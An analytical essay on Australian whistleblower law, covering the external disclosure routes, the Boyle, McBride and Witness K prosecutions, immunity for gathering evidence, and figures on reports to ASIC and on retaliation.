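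If the danger qualified as an emergency, she could have reported to ASIC, given notice and called the newspaper, all on 2 March. A fire is a substantial danger, but the Act does not define "imminent". If one heater in several thousand might fail over ten years, a court could well decide that the danger was not imminent. She would have a stronger case if the company was about to ship a large batch for winter and most of its switches were faulty. Even then, the emergency route would let her tell the reporter only about the danger. It probably would not cover an allegation that a director had hidden the test results.

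Suppose instead that she works for a federal laboratory, where a colleague has falsified the heater's safety certificate. Telling her supervisor on 12 January would be enough to start the process. If the supervisor passed the report on that day and the authorised officer took 14 days to allocate it, the investigation would be due by 26 April. After that date, she could tell a newspaper, a consumer group or a union without giving notice if the investigation was still unfinished, the Ombudsman had not extended the deadline and the disclosure was not contrary to the public interest. But if the head of the laboratory had refused in February to investigate, she would have had only the emergency route.

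An official who gets any of this wrong may be dismissed, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that they could also be committing a crime under section 122.4 of the Criminal Code, which covers unauthorised disclosure by current and former federal officers. They would lose the PID Act's protection of their identity for that disclosure as well.

### No known success in court

No court appears to have ruled that section 1317AAD or the PID Act's external and emergency routes protected a disclosure to a journalist, a member of parliament or the public. David McBride gave military documents to the ABC and Richard Boyle spoke to the press about the tax office, but neither obtained a ruling that the PID Act protected him for doing so.

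This does not prove that the routes never work, because few people use them and a well-advised employer may decide not to challenge a disclosure that met every condition. But it leaves unclear how a court would interpret "imminent", or how many documents a person may hand over. The KPMG whistleblower's approach to Senator O'Neill could have raised some of these questions. Section 1317AAD would have protected it only if it followed a protected report to ASIC or APRA, and KPMG's partnership structure made even that uncertain.

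Section 23 of the PID Act eases the burden of proof for an official who claims immunity in court, much as the tax regime does. The official need only point to evidence of a "reasonable possibility" that the immunity applies, and the other side must then disprove it. A company whistleblower would probably have to prove each condition.

### Strict conditions or a general defence

There are good reasons to require whistleblowers to try official channels first. Government agencies hold tax records, medical files and the names of informants, and companies hold their customers' data. Nobody can make this information secret again once a newspaper has printed it. Publicity can also be unfair to the people accused, who may be innocent and cannot sue a whistleblower who has immunity. It may prompt guilty people to destroy evidence before investigators arrive. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also argues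 that an internal report lets an agency remove a danger as quickly as possible.

These arguments are strongest while someone is investigating competently, and much weaker once the authorities have refused to investigate or have run out of time. They also give little support to some of the detailed conditions, since it makes no difference to the accused whether a notice arrives on day 89 or day 91.

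Critics have objected to the conditions from the start. *Key Issues*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on the original PID bill, records concerns that the requirements for external disclosure were too numerous and uncertain. In Human Rights Watch's *Joint Civil Society Submission*, fourteen organisations, including unions, human rights groups and a journalists' association, now call for a general public interest defence as a "fail-safe". The existing routes would remain, in simpler form, but a person who failed to meet their conditions could still argue in court that the disclosure was justified in the public interest.

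Two cases from before the PID Act show whom such a defence might help. Ananian-Welsh and colleagues describe Allan Kessing, a customs officer who wrote two confidential reports in 2003 about serious security failures at Sydney Airport. His superiors did not act on them. In 2005 *The Australian* published details, which led to an inquiry and a $220 million security upgrade. Kessing has always denied leaking the reports, but he received a nine-month suspended sentence. The PID Act might not protect an officer who leaked such reports today, because the external route requires an internal disclosure first, and the reports would not count as one if writing them was part of the officer's ordinary job.

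Andrew Wilkie, an intelligence analyst, resigned in 2003 and told a television journalist that the government's case for invading Iraq was unsupported. He admitted that this was illegal, but nobody prosecuted him, and he later became a member of parliament. The PID Act would not have protected him, because he revealed intelligence information and his complaint was about government policy. A general defence would have given him an argument, unless Parliament excluded intelligence information from that defence too.

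The main weakness of a general defence is that someone deciding whether to call a reporter could not know whether it applied until a judge decided, perhaps years later. But the present law is not very predictable either, because the PID Act already requires officials to weigh a long list of public interest factors for themselves. The case for a defence is strongest for people who tried the official channels and missed a step, and weakest for someone who went straight to the press with other people's private records. Parliament could help many of the first group without a general defence, by letting officials go to a journalist or member of parliament after an unjustified refusal to investigate and by excusing harmless mistakes about notice.

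The government has proposed a different change to the public sector's rules in a draft bill, which the Attorney-General's Department released for consultation in September 2025 (*Public sector whistleblower reforms*, 2025). Officials would have to complain to a new Whistleblower Ombudsman before making an external disclosure. *Submission on the Exposure Draft of the Public Interest Disclosure* (Bendall, 2025), by the acting Ombudsman, explains that the bill would also replace the public interest test. The official would instead have to reasonably believe that the disclosure would not harm security, defence, or international or federal–state relations, endanger anyone, prejudice a fair trial or reveal secret Cabinet information.

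Bendall considered the draft bill's test less ambiguous than the present one but warned that it could allow fewer disclosures. Suppose a Cabinet paper shows that ministers knew a welfare scheme was unlawful. At present, an official can argue that the seriousness of the wrongdoing outweighs Cabinet confidentiality. Under the draft bill, the official would not be protected for revealing the paper's contents, however serious the wrongdoing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide still applied the existing test in June 2026.

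## Immunity from prosecution and its limits: Boyle, McBride and Witness K

Section 10 of the PID Act, as Parliament passed it, gives a person immunity from liability "for making" a public interest disclosure. The immunity covers defamation claims over the report, but it does not protect deliberate lies.

The words "for making" leave open whether the immunity also covers gathering the evidence. An official who suspects fraud may copy an invoice, photograph a screen or record a conversation before telling anyone. In government, many of these preparatory acts are crimes in themselves. The Human Rights Law Centre's *South Australian Court of Appeal rules whistleblowers have no immunity*, a note on the leading case, records that a government review in 2023 found 875 secrecy provisions in Commonwealth law. Section 10 does not mention preparatory acts, and the Act had been in force for nine years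 before a court decided whether the section covers them.

### Richard Boyle and the tax office

Richard Boyle collected debts for the Australian Taxation Office in Adelaide. Ton reports in *'Investigating' not covered by whistleblower law* that staff there were told to use harsher tactics on individuals and small businesses. The tactics included garnishee notices, which require a bank to hand over money from a taxpayer's account. Boyle believed the office was applying its policy indiscriminately.

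On 12 October 2017 Boyle reported this within the tax office, in a form that met the Act's requirements. The official who dealt with the report wrongly decided that it did not concern serious disclosable conduct, and stopped the investigation. Boyle complained to the tax ombudsman and then, in 2018, appeared on the ABC's investigative programme *Four Corners*. Maddison (2025), in *‘Tough gig’*, credits his allegations with prompting reforms inside the tax office.

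Boyle had also photographed taxpayers' information and secretly recorded conversations with colleagues. Prosecutors alleged that he later shared the photographs with a lawyer through an encrypted email account. They charged him with 66 offences in 2019 and cut this to 24 in 2020, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *No Criminal Conviction for ATO Whistleblower Richard Boyle*. The lawyers Austin, Chand and Wright noted that the 24 charges carried up to 46 years in prison. InDaily's *Blow to tax office whistleblower as appeal rejected* (2024) describes the alleged offences as unlawfully gathering documents and recording conversations, so the case was mainly about how Boyle had gathered material for his complaint.

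Boyle asked the District Court of South Australia to rule before his trial that the PID Act made him immune. Judge Liesl Kudelka rejected the claim in March 2023.

### Does "making" a report include preparing it?

Boyle was immune from prosecution for the internal report itself. The appeal, *Boyle v Director of Public Prosecutions (Cth)*, was about how far that immunity extended to what he did before making the report. Boyle argued that making a disclosure is a process, and that the immunity covers earlier acts that reasonably form part of it. The Human Rights Law Centre, which the court allowed to assist with argument, proposed a narrower test, under which the earlier act would have to be sufficiently connected to the disclosure and reasonably necessary for making a valid one. The Director replied that if Parliament had meant to let people gather evidence illegally, it would have said so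 clearly.

On 19 June 2024 the South Australian Court of Appeal unanimously adopted the Director's reading. The judges took "making" to mean doing something, as in making a phone call, rather than constructing something, as in making a table. They relied mainly on the structure of the Act, under which officials disclose and agencies investigate. Justice Doyle pointed out that investigating is the job of the agency's head, and that an official needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information tends to show wrongdoing, so nobody has to collect proof to qualify. Justice Lovell did not think the scheme needed whistleblowers to be free to investigate for themselves.

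This reading of the Act is hard to fault. The protection for witnesses, which Parliament added in 2023, has much the same limit. A clerk who hands over an invoice at an investigator's request has immunity for doing so, but section 10 would not protect the clerk for secretly photographing the invoice a week earlier in order to report it.

The practical part of the reasoning is less convincing because it assumes that an agency will investigate properly once it has the information, which the tax office did not do. An official in Boyle's position then has to persuade the Ombudsman, or perhaps a journalist, that the agency got it wrong, and will struggle to do so without documents.

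Boyle also argued that he made a protected disclosure to a lawyer when he uploaded his material to the encrypted account, where his lawyer could perhaps see it. Justice Lovell held that, on the facts, the upload was not a disclosure to a lawyer. An official who wants legal advice would be wise to ask the lawyer what to send before sending or storing anything.

Seven judges of the High Court of Australia refused Boyle permission for a further appeal in *Boyle v Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions & Anor* (2024), because it lacked sufficient prospects of success. Courts elsewhere in Australia will normally follow the Court of Appeal's reading of a federal statute. The Corporations Act also gives immunity for "making" a disclosure, so company employees who copy files probably face the same risk.

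### Four guilty pleas and no conviction

In May 2025 Boyle pleaded guilty to four charges under a deal with prosecutors, who dropped the rest. According to KarmActive's *Boyle Whistleblower Case*, he admitted disclosing protected information, making a record of protected information, recording another person's tax file number, and using a listening device to record a private conversation. The last three offences consist of gathering information.

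Patrick (2025), in *One Last Swipe*, reported from the sentencing hearing that the authorities still wanted a conviction but did not press for prison. Rex Patrick, a former senator, founded the Whistleblower Justice Fund and campaigned for Boyle. On 28 August Judge Kudelka, who had rejected the immunity claim two years earlier, recorded no conviction and imposed a $500 good behaviour bond for 12 months. According to Partis (2025), in *ATO whistleblower Richard Boyle given 12-month good behaviour bond*, the judge accepted that Boyle's poor mental health was directly linked to the offending and found "extenuating circumstances".

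Prosecutors had a real interest in protecting taxpayers' privacy, since people must give the tax office their financial records and cannot control whether an official photographs them. But it is hard to see why conduct that ended without a conviction needed 66 charges and seven years. Boyle said in 2024 that the experience had left him "broken, physically, mentally and financially". The lenient sentence did not change the rule that had left him exposed to prosecution, and the next official who copies tax records may face a less sympathetic judge.

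### Who has to prove the immunity

Boyle lost even though section 23 of the PID Act eases the burden of proof for officials who claim immunity. Judge Kudelka treated the claim as a civil proceeding, so the prosecution had to disprove the immunity on the balance of probabilities rather than beyond reasonable doubt. Boyle unsuccessfully challenged this treatment on appeal.

The 2024 change to the tax regime helps whistleblowers in a similar way. Suppose a bookkeeper tells the Commissioner of Taxation that a restaurant chain is hiding its cash takings, and the chain sues her for breach of confidence. Before the change, she would probably have had to prove that she met each condition for protection. Now she needs only evidence that suggests a reasonable possibility that she did, and the chain must then prove otherwise. This matters most when the facts are disputed, for example if the chain denies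 that she ever worked for it.

An easier burden of proof could not help Boyle, because he lost on the meaning of a word. The bookkeeper could have the same problem if the chain sued her for copying its till records rather than for reporting them, because the tax regime's immunity also applies to making the report.

### What David McBride took, and why

The facts that David McBride and the prosecution agreed on, set out in the ACT Supreme Court's *R v McBride (No 4)* (2024), complicate his public reputation as the army lawyer who exposed war crimes in Afghanistan.

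McBride served twice in Afghanistan, the second time in 2013 as legal officer to a special forces task group. He came to believe that military police were investigating soldiers over civilian deaths without reasonable suspicion of a crime, because senior commanders wanted to satisfy politicians and the public. In one incident he cited, a bullet had passed through an armed man and killed a child asleep behind him.

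In May 2014 McBride complained to the federal police, who told him that he had not disclosed evidence of a crime. He also complained to the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, who deals with complaints about military justice, and in August he delivered a full submission with 86 supporting documents. Nobody could then make a PID Act disclosure about the military directly to the Inspector-General. An investigating officer explained to McBride how to have his submission treated as one, but McBride declined. A year later, the inquiry found that many of his complaints could not be substantiated, though it agreed that some of the military police's warrants had been invalid.

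Between May 2014 and December 2015 McBride also took home 235 documents, 207 of them classified "Secret". While the inquiry was running, he gave his submission and the supporting documents to two journalists, Chris Masters and Andrew Clark, who published nothing from them. In 2016 he put some of his material on a website, where Daniel Oakes of the ABC found it. McBride gave Oakes a larger set of documents that May.

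In July 2017 the ABC published *The Afghan Files*, which included allegations that Australian special forces had killed unarmed men and children. McBride told police that Oakes had warned him beforehand that the story would be the opposite of the one he wanted, and that he had told Oakes never to call him again.

McBride later described his purpose differently. In an affidavit quoted by Green Left, he said he wanted Australians to know that soldiers were murdering Afghan civilians and that military leaders were at the very least looking the other way. In both accounts he accused the leadership of dishonesty. But in his 2014 submission he defended the soldiers at length, so the judge had good reason to find that the ABC's articles were the "exact opposite" of what McBride had intended.

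The reporting was still of great public importance. The Independent notes that a four-year inquiry led by Major General Paul Brereton found in 2020 that special forces had allegedly killed 39 unarmed prisoners and civilians. McBride's supporters say the inquiry vindicated him. Brereton did use some information from McBride's submission to identify issues, but that submission was lawful, and the military had started the inquiry more than a year before it learned of the leaks. The judge therefore gave McBride no credit for the inquiry when assessing how serious his crimes were.

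### An offence with no public interest defence

Police searched McBride's house in February 2018 and arrested him that September. He claimed immunity under the PID Act in February 2020, but after several postponements he dropped the claim when it came up for hearing in October 2022, so no court ruled on it.

McBride's claim to immunity would probably have failed. The Act ordinarily requires an internal disclosure before one to a journalist, and McBride had turned down the chance to have his submission treated as an internal disclosure. He also went to Masters and Clark before the inquiry had finished. Even if the Act had protected those conversations, the later ruling against Boyle suggests that it would not have protected taking the documents home, which was the basis of the theft charge.

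McBride then had to rely on the wording of the offence. Section 73A of the Defence Act makes it a crime for a member of the Defence Force to communicate military information outside the course of their official duty. It has no public interest defence. McBride's lawyers therefore argued that the oath he swore on joining gave him a duty to act in the public interest, and that this duty could extend to telling a journalist.

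AAP reported that the prosecutor, Trish McDonald, replied that disobeying orders because of one's own view of the public interest would be "the antithesis of service". McKnight (2023) reports that Justice David Mossop agreed with the prosecution on 15 November 2023 and said he would direct the jury that McBride's duty did not allow him to disobey orders in the public interest. McBride sought permission to appeal. Chief Justice McCallum called his argument "an ambitious one", and the court refused permission the next day. On 17 November he pleaded guilty to one count of theft and two of unlawfully communicating military information.

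The ruling makes sense for an army, which could not function if officers had no duty to obey orders they thought were against the public interest. But it also meant no jury would consider whether the public needed to know what was in the documents. With a public interest defence, McBride could have asked a jury to weigh the value of the ABC's reporting against the danger of handing over so many secrets. He might well have lost, since he gave the journalists far more than they needed to understand his complaint, and their reporting did not serve the purpose for which he gave it to them.

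### McBride's sentence

On 14 May 2024 Justice Mossop sentenced McBride to five years and eight months in prison, with no parole for 27 months. The judge accepted that McBride had not acted for money or to help an enemy, and that mental illness had contributed in a minor way to his offending. He did not accept that McBride had believed his actions were lawful, saying McBride was "not such a bad lawyer" as that.

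Several things counted heavily against McBride. He was a senior legal adviser with access to top-secret material and had completed security training five times. He took documents repeatedly over 19 months and showed no remorse. Both sides agreed that disclosing many of the documents would have been likely to harm Australia's defence, security or international relations at the time. Defence had to warn foreign partners that outsiders might have seen their information, and took precautions for future operations, though there was no evidence that anyone except the journalists had read the documents.

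Nobody had previously faced a charge under section 73A(1), so the prosecution supplied sentences from cases under other secrecy laws. The ACT Supreme Court describes these among others:

| Offender | What the offender did | Maximum penalty for the main offence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lappas, an intelligence analyst | Gave secret documents to a sex worker to sell to a foreign power | 7 years | 27 months, with release after 6 |
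| Crowley, a junior prosecution lawyer | Leaked documents about a planned prosecution to the suspect's son | 2 years | 15 months, with release after 6 |
| Scerba | Posted two pages of a defence intelligence report online | 2 years | 12 months, with release after 3 |
| Kessing, a customs officer | Gave journalists two reports on airport security, according to the court | 2 years | 9 months, suspended |
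| McBride | Took 235 military documents and gave many of them to journalists | Any term of imprisonment | 68 months, with parole possible after 27 |

It is uncomfortable that McBride, who gave secrets to the press, spent more than four times as long in prison as the sentence required of a man who tried to sell secrets to a foreign power. The main explanation is the maximum penalty. Parliament introduced the unlimited term for section 73A in 1941, and McBride's lawyers argued that the judge should look to the two-year limits in similar laws. Justice Mossop refused because in 2001 Parliament had repealed the other offences that carried the unlimited term but kept this one. McBride's case also differs from the others in the number of documents involved. Still, it shows how severely the law can treat a disclosure to a journalist when there is neither an immunity nor a defence to argue.

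The ACT Court of Appeal dismissed McBride's appeals against conviction and sentence in May 2025. Arab News' *Australia whistleblower who exposed war crime allegations loses bid* reports that the judges rejected his argument about his oath and held that the oath obliged him to discharge his duties "according to the law". On 9 October, all seven judges of the High Court of Australia refused him permission to appeal further against the conviction, finding insufficient reason to doubt the Court of Appeal's decision (*McBride v The King*, 2025).

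McBride left prison on parole on 13 August 2026, after serving the full 27 months, according to Michael West Media's *Whistleblower David McBride walks free from prison* (2026). He must serve the rest of his sentence, which runs until 13 January 2030, in the community under strict conditions.

### Witness K, Bernard Collaery and the power to stop a case

Witness K, whose name remains secret, is a former officer of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service, the country's foreign spy agency. He was at the centre of allegations that the agency bugged government offices in Timor-Leste in 2004, while Australia was negotiating with its much poorer neighbour over oil and gas under the sea between them. Bernard Collaery was his lawyer.

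In 2018 prosecutors, with the consent of Attorney-General Christian Porter, charged both men over the release of information about the agency. Witness K pleaded guilty to conspiring to reveal such information, and in June 2021 a magistrate gave him a three-month suspended sentence. Witness K sat behind screens, and the court heard part of the case in private.

The PID Act could not have helped Witness K. His offence predated it, and even now the Act does not let an official take intelligence information to the press or a foreign government.

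Much of Collaery's fight against his charges was about how much of his trial would be secret. The government asked for parts of it to be held in private under a 2004 law on national security information in court cases, and in 2020 Justice Mossop largely agreed. The ACT Court of Appeal overturned his decision in October 2021. It doubted that an open trial would create a significant risk to security, and thought that a secret one could seriously damage public confidence in the courts.

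Collaery's trial never took place. In July 2022 a new Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, ended the case using a power in section 71 of the Judiciary Act, as Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Let's Get Boyle* explains. Campaigners asked him to do the same for Boyle and McBride, but he refused, saying the power was for very unusual and exceptional circumstances.

Dreyfus's caution is defensible in principle. An Attorney-General who regularly stopped prosecutions of sympathetic defendants would come under pressure to do the same for political friends. It is harder to explain why he treated Collaery's case as exceptional but not Boyle's. Boyle had used the official channel first, the tax office had mishandled his report, and Dreyfus himself had said that the PID Act needed significant reform.

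Prosecutors also have discretion over whether to bring a case. In 2019, police raided the ABC's Sydney headquarters for evidence about McBride's leak. The Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions concluded that there was a reasonable prospect of convicting the journalist, Oakes, but that prosecuting him would not be in the public interest. Oakes avoided trial because of that decision, and the law gave him no more certainty than it gave McBride, his source.

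Such decisions come after the charges or, at best, after the police have searched the person's home, and Collaery waited four years for his. Someone deciding whether to report wrongdoing therefore can't rely on them.

### Should the law protect preparatory acts?

A government consultation that closed in December 2023 included the option of clarifying which preparatory acts the PID Act's immunity covers. Supporters of reform generally want a reasonableness test. Patrick, for example, told Boyle's supporters after the sentencing that the law should protect people who "do reasonable things" while preparing a disclosure.

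Boyle's own test would cover anything that reasonably forms part of the process of making a report. The Human Rights Law Centre's test would cover much less, because it also requires that the act be reasonably necessary. Boyle might have failed it on some charges, since he could have described the debt-collection policy and told investigators which files to look at without recording anyone's tax file number. His argument for the secret recordings would have been stronger if managers were giving the instructions only by word of mouth.

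Privacy is the strongest objection to immunity for collecting evidence in a case like Boyle's. He wanted to protect the taxpayers whose details he photographed, but they had not agreed to being included. Colleagues whom a whistleblower records may be innocent, and may say things about their health or families that are unrelated to the allegation. An immunity that covered every act of collection would also protect someone who copied a whole database in the hope of finding wrongdoing.

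Security is the strongest objection in a case like McBride's. He kept his documents in plastic tubs in a living-room cupboard, and when he put the house up for sale in February 2018, prospective buyers walked through it while he was out. Nobody has investigated whether any of them opened the cupboard, but Defence still had to warn its foreign partners. Much of the potential harm therefore came from taking and storing the documents, before any journalist published anything.

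A test of necessity would address much of both objections. It would not have covered McBride's thefts, because the judge found that he could prepare his complaint at work and had no need to take the documents home. Parliament could also limit the immunity to information the person already had permission to see, and require them to copy no more than the report needs and store it safely. They could lose protection if they passed the copies to anyone not entitled to receive them. Secret recordings probably need a stricter rule than copied documents, because they intrude on other people and capture whatever those people say.

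Even a careful test would leave whistleblowers unsure whether they were protected. An official has to decide what is necessary before the investigation begins, often without knowing whether the agency will take the report seriously, while a judge will decide the same question years later with the whole file available. The law could reduce that problem by letting officials ask the Ombudsman to secure evidence quickly, so that someone who feared a manager would delete emails would not need to copy them. This would help only if the Ombudsman acted within days and the official was willing to report before being sure.

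A federal official is immune from prosecution for making an allegation, but can go to prison for first copying even two pages that prove it. Extending the immunity to preparing a disclosure would at least remove this odd result. Until Parliament changes the law, the safest course for an official is to report what they have seen, list the files, dates and people that would confirm it, and leave the documents where they are.

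## What the figures show

Most people who report wrongdoing never face a prosecution like Boyle's or McBride's. A company, an agency or a regulator deals with their reports, usually in private. Only a few sets of figures show the outcomes, and different bodies collected them for different purposes.

### Reports to ASIC

ASIC now handles about three times as many whistleblower reports as it did before the 2019 reforms.

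| Period (July to June) | Average reports a year | Share needing no further action | Reports that went further, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–19, under the old law | 227 | About 94% | About 14 |
| 2019–22 | 745 | About 92% | About 60 |
| 2022–25 | 727 | About 91% | About 65 |

Vivienne Brand and Jordan Tutton calculated the first two averages from ASIC's data for a submission to the Senate's economics committee. The committee repeated them in *Approach to investigation* (Parliament of Australia, 2024), a chapter of its report on ASIC. The third average comes from Mallesons' *Where to from here?* and covers the reports ASIC assessed, not those it received. In the latest of those years, ASIC assessed 702 reports, more than the year before, and about 93% needed no further action, according to its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025).

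The last column of the table is calculated from the other two. The number of reports that went further roughly quadrupled, while the share that ASIC closed fell slightly. If the reforms had only brought in more hopeless complaints, the share closed should have risen.

Some of the increase may be due to reclassification. The reforms extended protection to former staff, so ASIC may have counted a letter from a former accountant as an ordinary misconduct report in 2018 but as a whistleblower report in 2020. Many employees probably also learned from the new company policies that they could go to ASIC.

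"No further action" covers three outcomes. ASIC may have too little evidence, the report may not disclose a breach that ASIC can act on, or the breach may fall under another regulator. ASIC does not report how much of the 93% falls under each. An allegation with too little evidence may still be true. An allegation that falls under another regulator may be both true and well supported, but the whistleblower has to start again there, usually without the corporate regime's protection.

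The law may partly cause the shortage of evidence, since a cautious whistleblower will not risk copying files. ASIC then has to decide whether to spend money looking for those files.

Whistleblower reports to ASIC do not seem much more likely to progress than reports from the public. In 2024–25 ASIC finalised 12,588 misconduct reports from the public and referred about 6% of them for action. It closed all but about 7% of whistleblower reports. The comparison is rough because more than a quarter of the public's reports were about scams, which ASIC handles separately.

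### The Senate's criticism

In July 2024 the Senate committee's first recommendation was that the government recognise that ASIC had "comprehensively failed to fulfil its regulatory remit" (Parliament of Australia, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission investigation and enforcement*, 2024). ASIC received tens of thousands of misconduct reports a year but had opened an average of 127 investigations a year over the previous five years. The share of reports from the public that it closed without further action had doubled in a decade, from 33% to 66%.

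Most of this evidence came from investors, liquidators and small businesses, so the criticism applies to how ASIC handles reports in general. Whistleblowers have reason to share it, since they need an answer more than most people do. The law firm Madgwicks told the committee it had sent ASIC a detailed report about a listed company and could not find out whether anyone was investigating.

ASIC replied that it is "not a complaint resolution body" and uses reports as intelligence to decide where to act. Its chair at the time, Joseph Longo, said it had the resources for around 150 to 200 investigations a year. ASIC also said it had started more court cases as the number of investigations fell.

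This is a reasonable account of how a regulator with limited money has to work, and a low rate of investigation does not by itself show that ASIC chose badly. Some individual cases are harder to defend. Between 2010 and 2022, ASIC received 22 misconduct reports about the company Greywolf Resources. It took limited steps but did not pursue the allegations, partly because it thought the supporting material was insufficient. ASIC says it did not learn that investors had lost money until August 2022, when *Four Corners* broadcast a programme about the company.

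The committee wanted a law requiring ASIC to investigate reports "at an appropriate rate". Nobody has said what rate would be appropriate, and a quota could push ASIC towards easy cases. The committee's proposal for consistent public data on how ASIC handles reports is better and had wider support. Government members of the committee backed more transparent reporting of data in Parliament of Australia's *Government Senators' additional comments*, though they saw no need to legislate for it.

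### Inside 134 companies

Far more reports stay inside companies. In September 2025, 134 companies answered 47 questions from ASIC about their whistleblower programs and the reports they had received in the year to June. ASIC did not check the answers. It chose companies mostly at random to fill quotas for industry, size and stock-exchange listing, but deliberately included more from finance (ASIC 2025).

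The companies had received 8,095 reports in total, but that figure is a poor guide to a typical Australian workplace. Half the companies included staff outside Australia in their figures, and those companies received about 82% of the reports. Ten mining companies received about 45%. The median company received 0.22 reports for every 100 employees, or roughly two a year for a firm of 1,000 people. Thirty companies received none, including six with more than 2,500 employees.

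**Workplace complaints.** For 68% of companies, the most common type of report concerned workplace mistreatment, a dispute or a grievance. ASIC asked each company only for its single most common type, so this figure doesn't show what share of all reports were about these matters. A Mallesons survey of 45 of its clients in July 2026 came closer to measuring that share. Three-quarters of them said that at least half of the complaints they received were wholly or partly about employment. According to ASIC, earlier research led by A J Brown of Griffith University also found that personal and workplace grievances were the most common type of report.

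**Protected and substantiated reports.** On average, companies judged that 39% of reports qualified for protection under the Corporations Act, and they substantiated 24% of those. At these rates, a company that received 100 reports would treat 39 as protected and find about nine of them probably true.

The companies made both judgements themselves. The average substantiation rate was 39% where the legal team investigated and 26% where human resources did. Companies whose investigations took less than three weeks on average substantiated only 15% of reports, about half the usual rate, but there were only four such companies. Lawyers may get stronger cases, and quick investigations may reflect simple allegations. Still, an unsubstantiated report is not necessarily wrong, as KPMG's first investigation shows.

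**Anonymity.** On average, more than half of the protected reports were anonymous. The companies with the smallest share of anonymous reports received more reports for their size. One plausible reason is that employees who trust their employer are more willing to speak up and to give their names. These figures come from only 43 companies.

**Staffing.** Few companies employ anyone whose main job is to protect whistleblowers. About 7% had a dedicated protection officer, 79% had added the duty to another role, and 14% had assigned it to nobody. Human resources was the team most likely to investigate (31% of companies), followed by a dedicated whistleblower officer or team (21%) and the legal team (17%). At Mallesons' clients, people with other duties ran 73% of programs, and only one of the 45 clients had a team that did nothing else.

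Only 11 of the 134 companies said their whistleblower program had led to any referral to a regulator or the police during the year. ASIC was surprised the number was so low, because many of the companies work in heavily regulated industries.

### How often whistleblowers suffer

Estimates of retaliation run from 3% to 75%, depending on who is asked.

The low figure comes from ASIC's questionnaire, in which about 3% of protected reports included an allegation that someone had mistreated a whistleblower. Of the 75 companies with any protected reports, 24 had received at least one such allegation. The 3% figure is almost certainly an underestimate, because it leaves out anyone who did not complain to the company about the retaliation. Employees who were fired for a first report have little reason to make a second one to the same hotline.

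The high figures come from people who sought help or wanted to be heard. *Submission* (Pender, Featherstone and colleagues, 2025), which the Human Rights Law Centre sent to a Senate inquiry, analysed the clients of the centre's legal service from August 2023 to July 2024. Of those who had reported wrongdoing before they came to the centre, 70% had suffered reprisals. A third of this group had lost their jobs, a quarter had experienced bullying or harassment, and almost a fifth had faced allegations or investigations themselves. In the online survey for the Moss Review in 2016, 75% of the whistleblowers who responded said they had suffered reprisals.

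People usually see a lawyer when something has gone wrong, and someone whose manager thanked them and fixed the problem is less likely to fill in a survey about whistleblower law. Neither sample can therefore support the inference Pender and colleagues draw from these figures, that whistleblowers face mistreatment "more often than not". The definition is also broad enough to include isolation by colleagues. The figures largely depend on the whistleblower's own view of why the harm happened, and a court may reject that view, as it did Reiche's.

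The figures show that retaliation is not rare. The legal service had advised about 150 people in its first two years, and more than 400 had contacted it. It is one small service and says it turns many people away.

### One award of $5,000

The best-known statistic in the Australian debate comes from *The Cost of Courage*, which the Human Rights Law Centre published in August 2023. The centre collected every whistleblower protection case that had reached judgment in Australia and found 70. The whistleblower succeeded in barely one in five, and a court awarded damages for a reprisal in only one case, where the sum was $5,000.

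Daniel Mulino, the minister responsible for the corporate and tax regimes, repeated the finding in July 2026 as context for Treasury's review (Mulino, 2026, *5th National Whistleblowing Symposium keynote speech and Q&A, Sydney*). He said courts had ordered compensation for one person in three decades, and he did not mention any later award. Reiche has lost since the count, and the penalty against TerraCom went to the Commonwealth, so neither case adds a second compensation award.

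The centre found no successful decision for a whistleblower under either of the two main federal laws, the PID Act and the Corporations Act, so the $5,000 award must have come under a state, territory or smaller federal statute.

The phrase "three decades" also makes the present federal laws' record look longer than it is. In August 2023 the PID Act was less than ten years old and the remade corporate regime was four years old. Claims can take years to reach judgment. The centre's count is good evidence about the older laws but much weaker evidence about the reversed burden of proof.

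It also counts only judgments under whistleblower laws. An employee sacked after reporting fraud may sue under the Fair Work Act instead, and money won that way would probably not appear in the count. Mallesons reports that whistleblowing matters increasingly arise within or alongside such employment claims.

### Do the laws fail?

Seventy judgments in thirty years is a little over two a year. The low number of awards could have several causes, some of which would be encouraging, but critics infer that the laws do not work.

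Settlements may explain the low success rate in court. A company with a weak defence has good reason to pay before trial and ask for confidentiality in return, which would leave the courts with the claims that employers expect to win. But settlements depend on what a court might award. If nobody has won more than $5,000 for a reprisal, a whistleblower's lawyer has little leverage beyond bad publicity and the cost of a trial.

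The laws may also prevent retaliation, which would not show up in court cases. Some evidence comes from Mallesons' clients, 22% of whom worry that a routine employment decision could count as detriment, while 77% treat borderline reports as protected to a moderate or large extent. These employers seem to be changing their behaviour because of a law that has produced almost no awards. However, they are clients of a large law firm that advises on the subject, so they are probably more careful than most.

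Companies may be fixing problems internally. In ASIC's questionnaire, 42% of companies said disciplinary action was the most common result of a substantiated report, and 24% said staff training was. In Mallesons' survey, 68% of respondents said they had received more reports over the past three years, while the number reaching ASIC stayed roughly level. Internal channels may be working better, or employees may be using them for more workplace complaints.

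Finally, people may say nothing. Among companies with at least 5,000 employees, those with regular training about whistleblowing had a median of 0.45 reports per 100 employees, compared with 0.05 for those with no training. ASIC plausibly concludes that informed and confident employees are more likely to speak up. But only about 11 companies across all sizes offered no training, so the lower figure is based on a handful of firms. Companies that don't offer training may also fail to record the reports they get.

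One legal service has met far more people who say they suffered reprisals than the courts have heard in a comparable period, so a lack of reprisals is the least plausible explanation for the small number of court claims. Most of these people must have settled, given up or never started a claim. Pender and colleagues say that reprisal cases will rarely go to court unless the whistleblower already has money and could win a large sum, and an award of $5,000 would not pay for a day of trial.

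The evidence is therefore fairly strong that the right to compensation has failed as a practical remedy for ordinary people. The evidence that the laws as a whole have failed is much weaker, because they are also meant to discourage retaliation and encourage reporting. The jump in reports to ASIC after July 2019 is modest evidence that they do encourage reporting.

Better data could separate these explanations:

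| Possible explanation for so few awards | What should be true if it is right | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Employers settle good claims | Many claims begin, few reach judgment, and the payments are substantial | Numbers of claims filed and settled, with the sums but no names |
| The law deters retaliation | People who report keep their jobs and pay about as often as similar colleagues who do not | Employment records for both groups over several years |
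| Companies fix problems early | Employees agree that the wrongdoing stopped | Surveys of people who reported, not only of their employers |
| People stay silent | Many employees have seen serious wrongdoing and told nobody | Surveys of random samples of employees |
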